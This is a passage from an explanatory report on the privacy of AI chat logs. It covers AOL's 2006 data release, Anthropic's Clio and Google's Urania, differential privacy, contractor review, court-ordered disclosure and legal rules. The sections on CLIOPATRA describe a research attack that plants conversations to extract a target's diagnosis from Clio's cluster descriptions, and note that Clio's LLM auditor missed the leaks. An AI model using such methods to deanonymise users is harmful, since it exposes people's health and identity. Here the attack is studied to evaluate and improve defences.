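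Van Rootselaar's account was one of these, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others looked like it. OpenAI could find out by reviewing the accounts it banned under the old criteria and counting those it would refer today. An independent body could then check how many of those users later committed serious violence. If B is 100 times C, referring every such account would be justified with one attacker among 50 accounts (q = 2%), but not with one among 5,000 (q = 0.02%).

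Another advantage of old cases is that the police did not intervene. When police do intervene, a prevented attack can look the same afterwards as a false alarm, as happened in Florida.

To estimate sensitivity, investigators would have to work backwards from known attacks, as Paparrizos and colleagues did from the diagnosis queries. After each serious attack, they could ask the main providers whether the attacker had an account, whether the software flagged it and what the reviewers decided. They could also estimate how much violence no threshold could catch by counting the attackers who used no assistant or never mentioned their plans to one.

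## What aggregation and added noise protect

In the summer of 2006, the American internet company AOL published about 21 million of its users' searches. It had replaced the account names with ID numbers, 657,426 of them according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). But every search from one account carried the same number, so anybody could read that account's searches together.

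User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision. Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, quotes the *New York Times* on how its reporters used these searches to identify Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. No single search had named her. Arnold also often looked up her friends' illnesses, so anyone who read the searches as her own medical history would have been wrong about her health.

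Google Flu Trends published far less than AOL did, but it worried privacy groups too. On 12 November 2008 two American advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Patient Privacy Rights, wrote to Google's chief executive. Their letter, EPIC's *Privacy and Google Flu Trends* (2008), called the service an important use of the data and asked Google to publish its technique for making searches anonymous. The Register (2008) reported that the groups wanted to know whether Google had succeeded where AOL had failed. Google replied, but EPIC complained in *Google Flu Trends and Privacy* that the reply did not show that nobody could reidentify the aggregate data.

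The published estimates probably could not be used to identify anyone, since each was a single percentage for a whole region. The groups had a stronger case about the searches that Google kept, which publishing only totals did not protect. They feared that a court or the president could force the company to investigate particular users, and pointed out that the US government had used census data to find and displace Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

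### Why a conversation gives more away

A query count records only that somebody typed certain words. AOL's users became identifiable because the company kept each person's searches together. A single conversation can contain as many clues to a person's identity as months of searches.

In an invented example, a city has a million residents, of whom one in 160 is a man of 47, one in 50 is a teacher, and one in 1,000 has a certain illness. If these traits are unrelated, the expected number of 47-year-old male teachers with the illness is 1,000,000 ÷ 160 ÷ 50 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.13. A man who mentions all of this while asking an assistant about his treatment is therefore probably the only person in the city who fits the description. A colleague who read the log could recognize him even if names and phone numbers had been deleted.

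### Clio's four layers

Clio publishes written descriptions of clusters as well as counts, so it has to keep such details out of the text. Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of protection:

1. Claude summarises each conversation, under instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. Claude describes each remaining cluster, again under instructions to leave out private information.
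4. Claude reads the descriptions as an auditor, and Clio removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

The team tested the layers on 5,000 conversations, using the auditor to score the text at each stage from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3 means the details might narrow the search to a few thousand people, which the team considered acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

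This is a good result, but language models both hid the private details and checked for leaks. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. However, the team made the bad examples by inserting fictional private details into harmless descriptions, so the test mostly measured whether the auditor could spot that kind of detail. There were also probably few clusters, about 50 if they averaged 100 conversations each, as the team assumed when estimating Clio's costs. Finding no leaks in 50 clusters is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 6%.

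A minimum cluster size gives little protection if the cluster descriptions quote users. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted recognisable strings, such as fake email addresses, in artificial conversations and had software describe each cluster by quoting examples from it. The descriptions leaked planted strings in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleting anything that looked like an identifier reduced the leaks to zero, but also removed 41% of the clusters. The deletion probably accounts for most of the reduction, since every remaining cluster still had planted strings in its conversations and the filter was set up to recognise them. Clio paraphrases instead of quoting, which removes the most obvious route for a leak.

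### An attack on a copy of Clio

Tamkin and colleagues had tested Clio on ordinary conversations. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested it against an attacker trying to expose a particular user. They built their own copy of Clio rather than attacking Anthropic's. For each of 100 targets, they hid one artificial medical conversation among 1,000 real ones from WildChat, added the attacker's own conversations, and checked whether Clio's cluster descriptions revealed the target's disease.

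The attacker had several advantages:

- knowing the target's age, sex and one symptom, as a friend might
- having a list of the 47 diseases that the target could have
- knowing which models Clio used and the minimum size of a cluster
- being able to add conversations to the data that Clio analysed
- being able to read the finished descriptions

The target's conversation was also always in the data. The table shows how often the attacker got an answer from the descriptions, and how often the answer was right, when different model families ran the copy.

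| Models running the copy | Targets for whom the attacker got an answer | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The most quoted result, 65%, is for Qwen, but Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude, so the Claude figure of 17% is the better guide to Clio itself. That figure represents only 17 people, and 17 right answers out of 17 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%.

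Even so, 17% is a serious leak, because the attacker knows which answers to trust. A language model that guessed the disease from age, sex and symptom alone was right 22% of the time, but nobody could tell which of its guesses were correct.

The attack became much less effective as the dataset grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker got an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. All the answers at the largest size were still correct.

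Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's auditor 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible score, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that age and sex are common information. A stranger who reads about a 47-year-old man with lung cancer can't tell who he is, but a neighbour might recognise him and learn his diagnosis.

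The first layer also let through more detail than the 1.5% in Anthropic's audit suggests. With Claude models, 49% of the summaries of target conversations still named the disease, and 22% gave the age. However, every target conversation was about an illness, so there was more to leak, and Anthropic's auditor would not have counted most of these details as private.

### Anthropic's response and the Imperial audit

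Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. The company acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubt this will be enough, because filters miss things and an attacker can disguise the results. In their tests with Claude, a disguised version of the attack got an answer for 25% of targets, and the undisguised version for 26%.

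Anthropic had meanwhile commissioned its own test. Before publishing the cluster descriptions from its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, it gave them to a privacy group at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to identify somebody. An attempt could also count as a success if it narrowed a sensitive description to a small set of real people. Anthropic reports that the group could not identify any user. The group did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the description had kept some of the software's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

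The audit assumed an outsider who works only from what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic also considered people who plant conversations, and judged that attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". These attackers would not know when Clio was sampling or what the researchers were asking, and their conversations would have to be picked in a random sample, form a cluster and get past human review.

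Annamalai and colleagues object that this overlooks people close to a study. An outside researcher, or a friend of one, may know the question and the dates in advance and could plant conversations using ordinary accounts. Anthropic's assessment covers planted conversations and dishonest researchers only as separate dangers. If the two are combined, they argue, Clio's privacy depends mainly on how hard it is to insert a very large number of conversations, and criminals already run automated accounts in bulk.

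Random sampling is the best part of Anthropic's case. Suppose users have 100 million conversations during a study (an invented number) and Clio samples 250,000 of them, about as many as in each of the pilot's studies. Each conversation then has a 1 in 400 chance of being picked, whatever the attacker does. Somebody who discussed an illness in 40 conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing at least once. The attacker would also have to plant 400 conversations, on average, for each one that reached the sample.

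An attack on a chosen person would therefore usually fail, and there is no evidence that anyone has tried one on the real Clio. The Imperial group failed to identify anyone, but it did not test planted conversations, so its result is weak evidence about attacks that use them. Requiring larger clusters will help mostly against people who only read the results, because an attacker's added conversations and accounts count towards the minimum.

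### A limit on what one conversation can change

Exact counts can reveal information about individuals even without an attack. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company suppresses the third category because it is too small, a reader can work out that one user was highly frustrated.

Differential privacy prevents this kind of deduction by adding random noise to the results. It is a mathematical guarantee that one person's or one conversation's presence barely changes what a company publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition, which compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation:

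Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in E] + δ

M is the whole procedure that produces the published result, including the noise, and E is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, in both directions, so no result can be much more likely with the conversation than without it. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much more likely, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and is often zero or close to it.

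The next table illustrates ε using the example of someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain conversation is in the data. It shows how far the published results could raise that estimate if δ is zero.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 1% suspicion could rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 1.04% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

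These are worst cases, and the real leak may be much smaller. The limit holds whatever else the person knows, even if they wrote every other conversation in the dataset. Clio's layers can't guarantee such a limit because they depend on a language model following instructions. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy for Clio but thought it difficult to apply to rich written descriptions.

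### How Urania works

Google researchers found a way to apply it by not letting the model that writes the descriptions see any conversations. Kairouz, who worked on the attack against Clio, also helped develop their system, Urania. It has five steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and another model turns the summary into a list of numbers, much as in Clio.
2. A private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. It adds noise, so no single conversation can move a centre very much. Urania then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
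3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds up how often each keyword occurs, adds noise to the totals and keeps the top few.
5. A language model writes the description from those keywords alone.

If the cluster contained the parent asking about a child's fever, the keywords might be "fever", "children" and "clinic". Even a faulty model could not reveal the cousin's flu in the description, because it would never have received that detail. The keyword list must not leak anything either, so Urania takes it from public conversations or chooses it with a separate private method.

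Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured what share of the topics in the ordinary descriptions also appeared in the private ones. Each value of ε below is the sum of the amounts they allowed for the individual steps.

| Total ε | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
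| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters Urania produced fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest. Topic coverage fell faster at first, dropping 36% between ε = 17 and ε = 14 while the number of clusters dropped 11%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering step systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation. They could not tell which kinds, which is a concern for anyone looking for an unusual harm.

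A language model that compared the two sets of descriptions preferred the private ones 62–70% of the time, but both sets averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately. Some of the private descriptions were wrong. For example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary system filed the conversation under Russian language support, but Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues think that human judges might notice this loss of detail more than the model did.

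Urania resisted the attack better than Clio did. Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on Urania with Claude models at ε = 25, a looser setting than any in the table, and 48% of the attacker's answers were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, so the attacker could no longer trust the descriptions. At ε = 50 the share of correct answers rose to 65% with Claude and 100% with Qwen, so a system can be formally differentially private and still protect nobody if ε is large enough.

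### Urania on image requests

Google used Urania to study how people create and edit images with its assistant, Gemini. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations from the start of 2026 without looking at any image or individual prompt. They published about 800 clusters, each with at least 50 conversations, and measured 21 features, such as whether the user asked for different lighting.

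All the published statistics together had an ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, a far stricter limit than any Liu and colleagues had tested. Random sampling probably explains much of the difference, because the results can reveal little about a conversation that Google probably never selected. If Google selected one conversation in 100 (a hypothetical rate), a procedure with an ε of 1.6 for the sample would have an ε of about 0.04 overall.

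The study produced believable results about common uses. For instance, nearly 80% of the conversations about social media trends asked for images with people in them. Tucker-Ray and colleagues write that the noise made precise comparisons impossible on finer questions, such as how the wording of prompts differed between kinds of use. They also kept only the social media clusters that matched trends they already knew about from the press and other sources. The study is therefore good evidence that researchers can describe popular uses of a product under a strict privacy limit, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can find rare or unexpected ones.

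### What noise does to a rare signal

Urania's noise on a count depends on how much one protected unit could change that count, but not on the size of the count itself. For the usual kind of noise, called Laplace noise:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × k ÷ ε

Here k is the most that one unit can add. If the provider wants to protect users and not just single conversations, k is the largest number of conversations that one user may contribute. The table uses ε = 1.

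| Conversations allowed per user | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that an empty cluster appears to hold 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | Practically zero |
| 10 | 14 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 71 | 27% |

Suppose 30 conversations describe the same bad reaction to a new medicine. With one conversation per user, the noise hardly matters, because a count of 30 already varies by five or six by chance. With 50 per user, the noise is about 71, enough to hide the cluster. In either case, the noise would barely affect a topic with 30,000 conversations, since 71 is about 0.2% of 30,000.

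The same noise would delay alerts. In the earlier example of a provider watching 2,000 clusters, a cluster that usually had 10 conversations a week set off an alert at 19. With the noise added and up to 50 conversations allowed per user, that cluster would have to reach more than 200 to stand out as clearly.

Keeping just one randomly chosen conversation per user could discard nearly all the relevant ones. If the 30 people who reacted badly to the medicine had 50 conversations each, and each mentioned the reaction in only one, the expected size of the cluster would fall from 30 to 0.6.

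Repeated publication also requires more noise, because the ε values of separate releases add up. To keep a user's total at 1 over a year of weekly figures, the provider would have to publish each week's figure with an ε of 1/52. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 74, even if each user added only one conversation a week.

A provider can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what to count. The number of users who report a fever, for example, changes by at most one when a user joins or leaves, no matter how many conversations that person has. Even at a standard deviation of 74, the noise would be trivial in a national count of 50,000. Differential privacy therefore works well for a national flu nowcast but poorly for finding a harm that nobody has thought of, because such a harm starts small and could be in any of thousands of clusters.

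### Protecting all of a user's conversations

Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, so for someone with 50 conversations in the data, the limit can be 50 times as loose. In the Gemini study, this would raise an ε of 0.04 to 2, which is still a meaningful limit. An ε of 5 would rise to 250, which is too loose to be meaningful. Liu and colleagues left protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work.

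*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes one solution. The system starts from a fixed list of concepts and measures how strongly each text expresses them. It adds up each user's contributions, scales them down if they exceed a cap, and adds enough noise to the totals across users to hide any one user's capped contribution. A language model then writes a report from the noisy totals, and a separate program rejects any statement that the totals do not support.

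Because the concepts stay the same, results can be compared from month to month, which may not be possible with Urania's clusters. However, the system can't detect a topic missing from its list. Razeghi tested it on consumer complaints and on product and restaurant reviews, so its performance on conversations with assistants is unknown.

All these methods assume that whoever runs the analysis is honest. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that relies less on this assumption. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. Only those programs can decrypt the data, and only inside secure hardware whose memory is encrypted so that even the company operating it cannot read it. The code is public, so outsiders can check that only differentially private totals leave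 the hardware.

Google already uses the system in its products, but the guarantee covers a single upload, not everything a user sends. Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that the operator might still learn something from indirect signs, such as how long a program runs or how large an encrypted file is.

### The provider's own copy

Secure hardware protects only the data processed inside it. If the provider also keeps an ordinary log of the same conversations, its staff can read them there. Clio's published clusters come from such a log, and Tamkin and colleagues state that a small number of authorised employees can open the individual records behind a cluster. Liu and colleagues say that Urania does not address the risks of collecting everyone's conversations in one place.

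Differential privacy could not replace that access for every purpose. An alert about one user has to depend heavily on what that user wrote, and differential privacy by definition rules this out. A provider that bans accounts or reports people to the police therefore needs records without this protection, and those records carry the risk that EPIC described in 2008.

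## Who may use the logs, and under what rules

A provider that keeps readable conversations to catch misuse may also want them for research or for improving its product, and a court may order it to hand them to somebody else. The main legal safeguard in Europe is purpose limitation, under which a company that collects personal data for one purpose should not use it for an incompatible one.

Anthropic uses Clio for research and for safety, with different privacy rules for each. In research runs, Clio drops small clusters, and Anthropic states that nobody, including its own staff, sees the underlying conversations. In safety runs, Anthropic lifts the limits on aggregation, and authorised staff can trace a result to the accounts behind it because bans apply to individual accounts. Users can therefore learn little about the safety runs from the protections in research runs, and the threat model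 that Anthropic published in 2026 does not cover its internal use of Clio.

Results gathered for one purpose can also be used for the other. When a research run finds a cluster of people breaking the rules, Anthropic shares the aggregated data with its Safeguards team as standard practice. The team gets a description and a count, not names, but could presumably then run its own search on the same subject.

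Users' consent may not match the eventual use either. METR's study used data from Claude Code users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The study instead estimated how much time coding agents save. Few people would object to that, since METR saw only aggregated results, but the users had not agreed to it.

### Contractors reading conversations

Cox (September 2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, partly so that it flatters users less. This aim is worthwhile, but a person who works with this material told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor reading their prompts.

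The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI first uses software to remove personal details. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI warns on its page about the software that it can miss uncommon identifiers. Reviewers also see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. The summary links things that one person wrote at different times, as the number assigned to each AOL user linked that user's searches.

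OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users about human readers, but it pointed to a help page after the article appeared. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action accusing the company of misleading people about privacy. Anthropic also has people review chats from users who have switched on the relevant setting. Google's Gemini carries a notice that people review some saved chats.

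OpenAI's usage researchers could not read the user messages they needed to measure their classifiers' error rates, but contractors improving the product can read the same kind of text. The text is equally sensitive in both cases, so the difference lies in the purpose.

### Requests from governments

The table combines OpenAI's report on the second half of 2025 with the totals OpenAI has published for the first half of 2026. "Non-content" means details such as a name, email address or payment record, and "content" means what the user and ChatGPT wrote.

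| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

The total rose from 309 to 794 in six months, much faster than the number of users did. The table leaves out US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI's range was 0–249.

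TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) puts the number of accounts disclosed in late 2025 at "more than 80". That figure matches only the accounts whose content OpenAI handed over. With the other two rows, the total is 392, if no account appears twice.

OpenAI received 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, which is few for a service with about a billion users. It made more referrals to the police on its own initiative, with more than 200 in the third quarter alone.

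But a single request can affect many people. Police have asked Google to identify people by what they searched for. After a fatal arson in Denver in 2020, they obtained a warrant for the accounts that had searched for the address of the house. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in search histories but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

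Police could ask an AI company to identify everyone who had discussed a certain poison. A classifier built to count such conversations would make that request much easier to fulfil.

### The New York Times case

A far larger disclosure came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT had written to users, to show that it copies or replaces their articles.

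On 13 May 2025 the court in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", and OpenAI objected that the order disregarded its users' privacy choices. The company normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order required it to keep deleted chats from most consumer accounts but did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers.

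The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve conversation logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI must keep the logs it had already saved under that duty, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep saving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains named by the publishers in the case, wherever the users are. The company said in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data.

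The publishers also wanted to examine logs themselves. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* states that they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) puts their initial request at 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, then proposed to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. A magistrate judge rejected that proposal, because conversations about other things could also show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026.

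Stein accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but thought three safeguards were enough: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting the plaintiffs' use of the logs. He also distinguished users from wiretap targets because users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI.

The second safeguard is weaker than it may appear because a conversation can identify its author without containing a name, so the restrictions on access matter more. OpenAI has complied with the order and says its controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

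In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accused it of deleting conversation logs. By early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case can be decided without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

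Most of the people in these logs have nothing to do with the case. Chats can also be used as evidence against the person who wrote them. TechSpot describes a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, a teenager had sued social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. He had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. A conversation with a lawyer or therapist generally has legal protection that a conversation with a chatbot lacks.

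### European limits on reuse

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company reuse personal data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists what the company must consider, including the link between the two purposes, how sensitive the data are and how the reuse could affect the person. Article 9 gives health data extra protection. A person's question about their own fever would usually count as health data, though a general question about fevers might not.

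Article 5 is more lenient toward research, treating scientific and statistical work as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards, such as removing names where possible. A weekly count of fevers would fit this exception far better than a list of people with fevers. Researchers still need a legal basis and must meet the extra conditions for health data.

The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous results, but it does apply to the work of producing them. Anthropic therefore assesses each research release against three tests from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines. Under these tests, nobody should be able to single out one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual.

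The company must also tell people who the recipients of their data will be. Constantin argues that a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, applies to Project Lily. The court held that this duty arises when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. The case concerned an EU agency that had passed written comments to a consultancy, so applying it to OpenAI is Constantin's inference, but a reasonable one because the rules for EU agencies closely follow the GDPR.

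### Access for researchers under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act can require a company to give approved researchers unpublished data. National regulators approve the researchers, who must be studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to public health. The article applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

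Whether it applies to an assistant depends on that designation and on which part of the product the designation covers. The Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, which a private chat does not do. ChatGPT's web search better fits the definition of a search engine. But in the test of 1,000 prompts described earlier, OpenAI's GPT searched the web for only 14% of them, so a designation limited to search could leave out most conversations.

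OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and ChatGPT Search under Articles 15 and 24, which require figures on moderation and complaints and also apply to smaller services. The letter does not mention researcher access.

### American and Canadian rules

US law limits disclosure of logs to the government more than it limits a company's own use of them. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally requires the government to get a warrant before it can obtain the contents of recent messages from a communications provider. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, the provider may disclose them voluntarily. It is debatable whether the Act covers conversations with an AI assistant.

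The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, insurers and the companies that work for them. It generally does not apply to a consumer chatbot, even if a user types in the same symptoms they told their doctor. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, so the wording of those promises matters. Some states go further, such as California, whose consumer privacy law limits companies to using personal information in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another compatible purpose.

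Federal law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, although they do not have to search for it. There is no similar general federal duty to report threats of violence. This helps explain why OpenAI files hundreds of times as many reports about child abuse as referrals about violence.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, also requires operators of companion chatbots to report some totals. The law defines these chatbots broadly as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain information that identifies users.

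This will give outsiders a regular figure, but it will count referrals, not people at risk. If a company lowers the threshold at which its chatbot suggests a crisis line, the total will rise even if the number of suicidal users stays the same. One person could also receive several referrals. To interpret a change in the total, the office would need to know how many users the chatbot has and when the company altered the threshold.

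PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for companies, permits but does not require them to tell the police about a suspected crime or an emergency without the user's consent. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised the Canadian government changes in a letter. Turning the permission into a duty might have led to a referral in that case, but the duty's design would matter. If a company faced a fine for each attacker it failed to report and no penalty for reporting harmless people, it would have good reason to report almost everyone its software flagged.

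### Three outside groups study Claude

Stanford, Oxford and METR got access to Claude data in 2026 because Anthropic chose to offer it, not under any of these rules. Anthropic picked the three groups for their expertise, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with a rough first attempt.

The groups wrote their own research questions. Anthropic's staff helped turn the questions into a form that Clio could run, and its lawyers and privacy team reviewed the final versions. Each study then used its own sample of about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic paid for the runs. The researchers received descriptions and counts but no conversations.

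The agreements let Anthropic review results on four grounds: accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and information that could help people break its rules. It could not block a finding because it was embarrassing. It asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of Clio's methods.

Anthropic withheld or edited a small part of each study's free-text results, as the table shows.

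| Study | Share of clusters affected | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the set of clusters that Anthropic removed because of a badly phrased question. The company told the researchers why it made each change and later published the same files they had received.

However, the two accounts of what was missing from Stanford's data differ. By Anthropic's account, it held back only descriptions of how people got around its safeguards, so most of the misuse was still in the data. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations, ones that broke its usage policies, which could suggest that no misuse remained.

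The pilot began in February and Anthropic published its account in August, by which time only Stanford had finished its write-up. Anthropic called the pilot slow by its own standards and "resource intensive", but did not give a cost. Most of the cost was presumably staff time, because Clio is cheap to run and staff checked every cluster by hand. Six months is acceptable for a study of how people work with AI, but a flu estimate has to arrive within days. A health agency would need Anthropic to approve a fixed set of questions in advance.

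The researchers chose their own questions and reached their own conclusions, but Anthropic drew the samples, ran the analysis and had the final say on what to share. An outsider could not check whether a sample was random. Shao and colleagues also note that they could not follow how individual conversations developed.

### Donated conversations and closed models

Researchers can avoid depending on the provider by asking users for their data. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses the ChatGPT or Gemini histories of 2,626 people in the United States who agreed to share them for payment. The data covered July to October 2025 and contained more than 1.1 million prompts, which the team divided into about 395,000 conversations.

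Wang and colleagues could read the text after direct identifiers had been removed. Team members labelled 4,000 conversations as health, finance or other, and used the labels to train a classifier. Shao and colleagues had labelled only ten conversations by hand for each of their questions, and none of those conversations were with Claude. About 41,500 of the donated conversations, roughly one in ten, ended up in the health dataset. That share is close to Rutgers University's estimate from its own volunteers.

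Donated data also keep each person's conversations together, so researchers can follow changes over time. Anthropic's three studies each used a separate sample from a single short period. But donated samples are small. If 0.15% of people had a condition, 2,626 volunteers would include about four of them. People who sell their chat histories may also differ from those who would not.

Google Flu Trends gave outsiders less than either approach. Outsiders could see the finished estimates, but Google chose the question and method and kept the search terms secret. Anthropic's pilot is a clear improvement because the researchers set the questions and anyone can examine the results.

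Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun a study. Google eventually gave selected institutions search data to build their own models, whereas the three groups in the pilot got answers to the questions they had submitted. They would have to go back to Anthropic with any other questions.

### When people think somebody is watching

Access to logs can also change the data in them. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), looked at how often people viewed 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Views had been rising before June 2013. They fell by roughly 20–30% after the revelations, depending on the measure, and tended to decline afterwards.

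The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches around the same date in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They asked people to rate search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the government and how embarrassing it would be if others found out. In the United States, searches fell mainly for terms people thought could get them into trouble. A later version, covering the US and 40 of its trading partners, found the largest falls for terms that were sensitive in both ways. Searches about health also fell in some countries, which is a more direct warning for disease surveillance than a fall in searches about terrorism.

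Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, so other news could explain part of the change. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, may have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations. Some people may have taken their questions to other websites or search engines instead of dropping them. The studies also concern government surveillance, and people may react differently to a company analysing its own logs.

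There is less evidence on assistants. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet nearly half had discussed health with a chatbot, and more than a third had discussed personal finances. The survey included only ChatGPT users, so it left out anyone who avoided ChatGPT because of privacy concerns.

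Even a modest effect could distort a health estimate. In the earlier example, a disclosure rate of 15% gave a measured share of 0.170%. If publicity about monitoring cut the disclosure rate by a fifth, to 12%, the measured share would fall to 0.146%, and the condition would appear to have become 14% less common.

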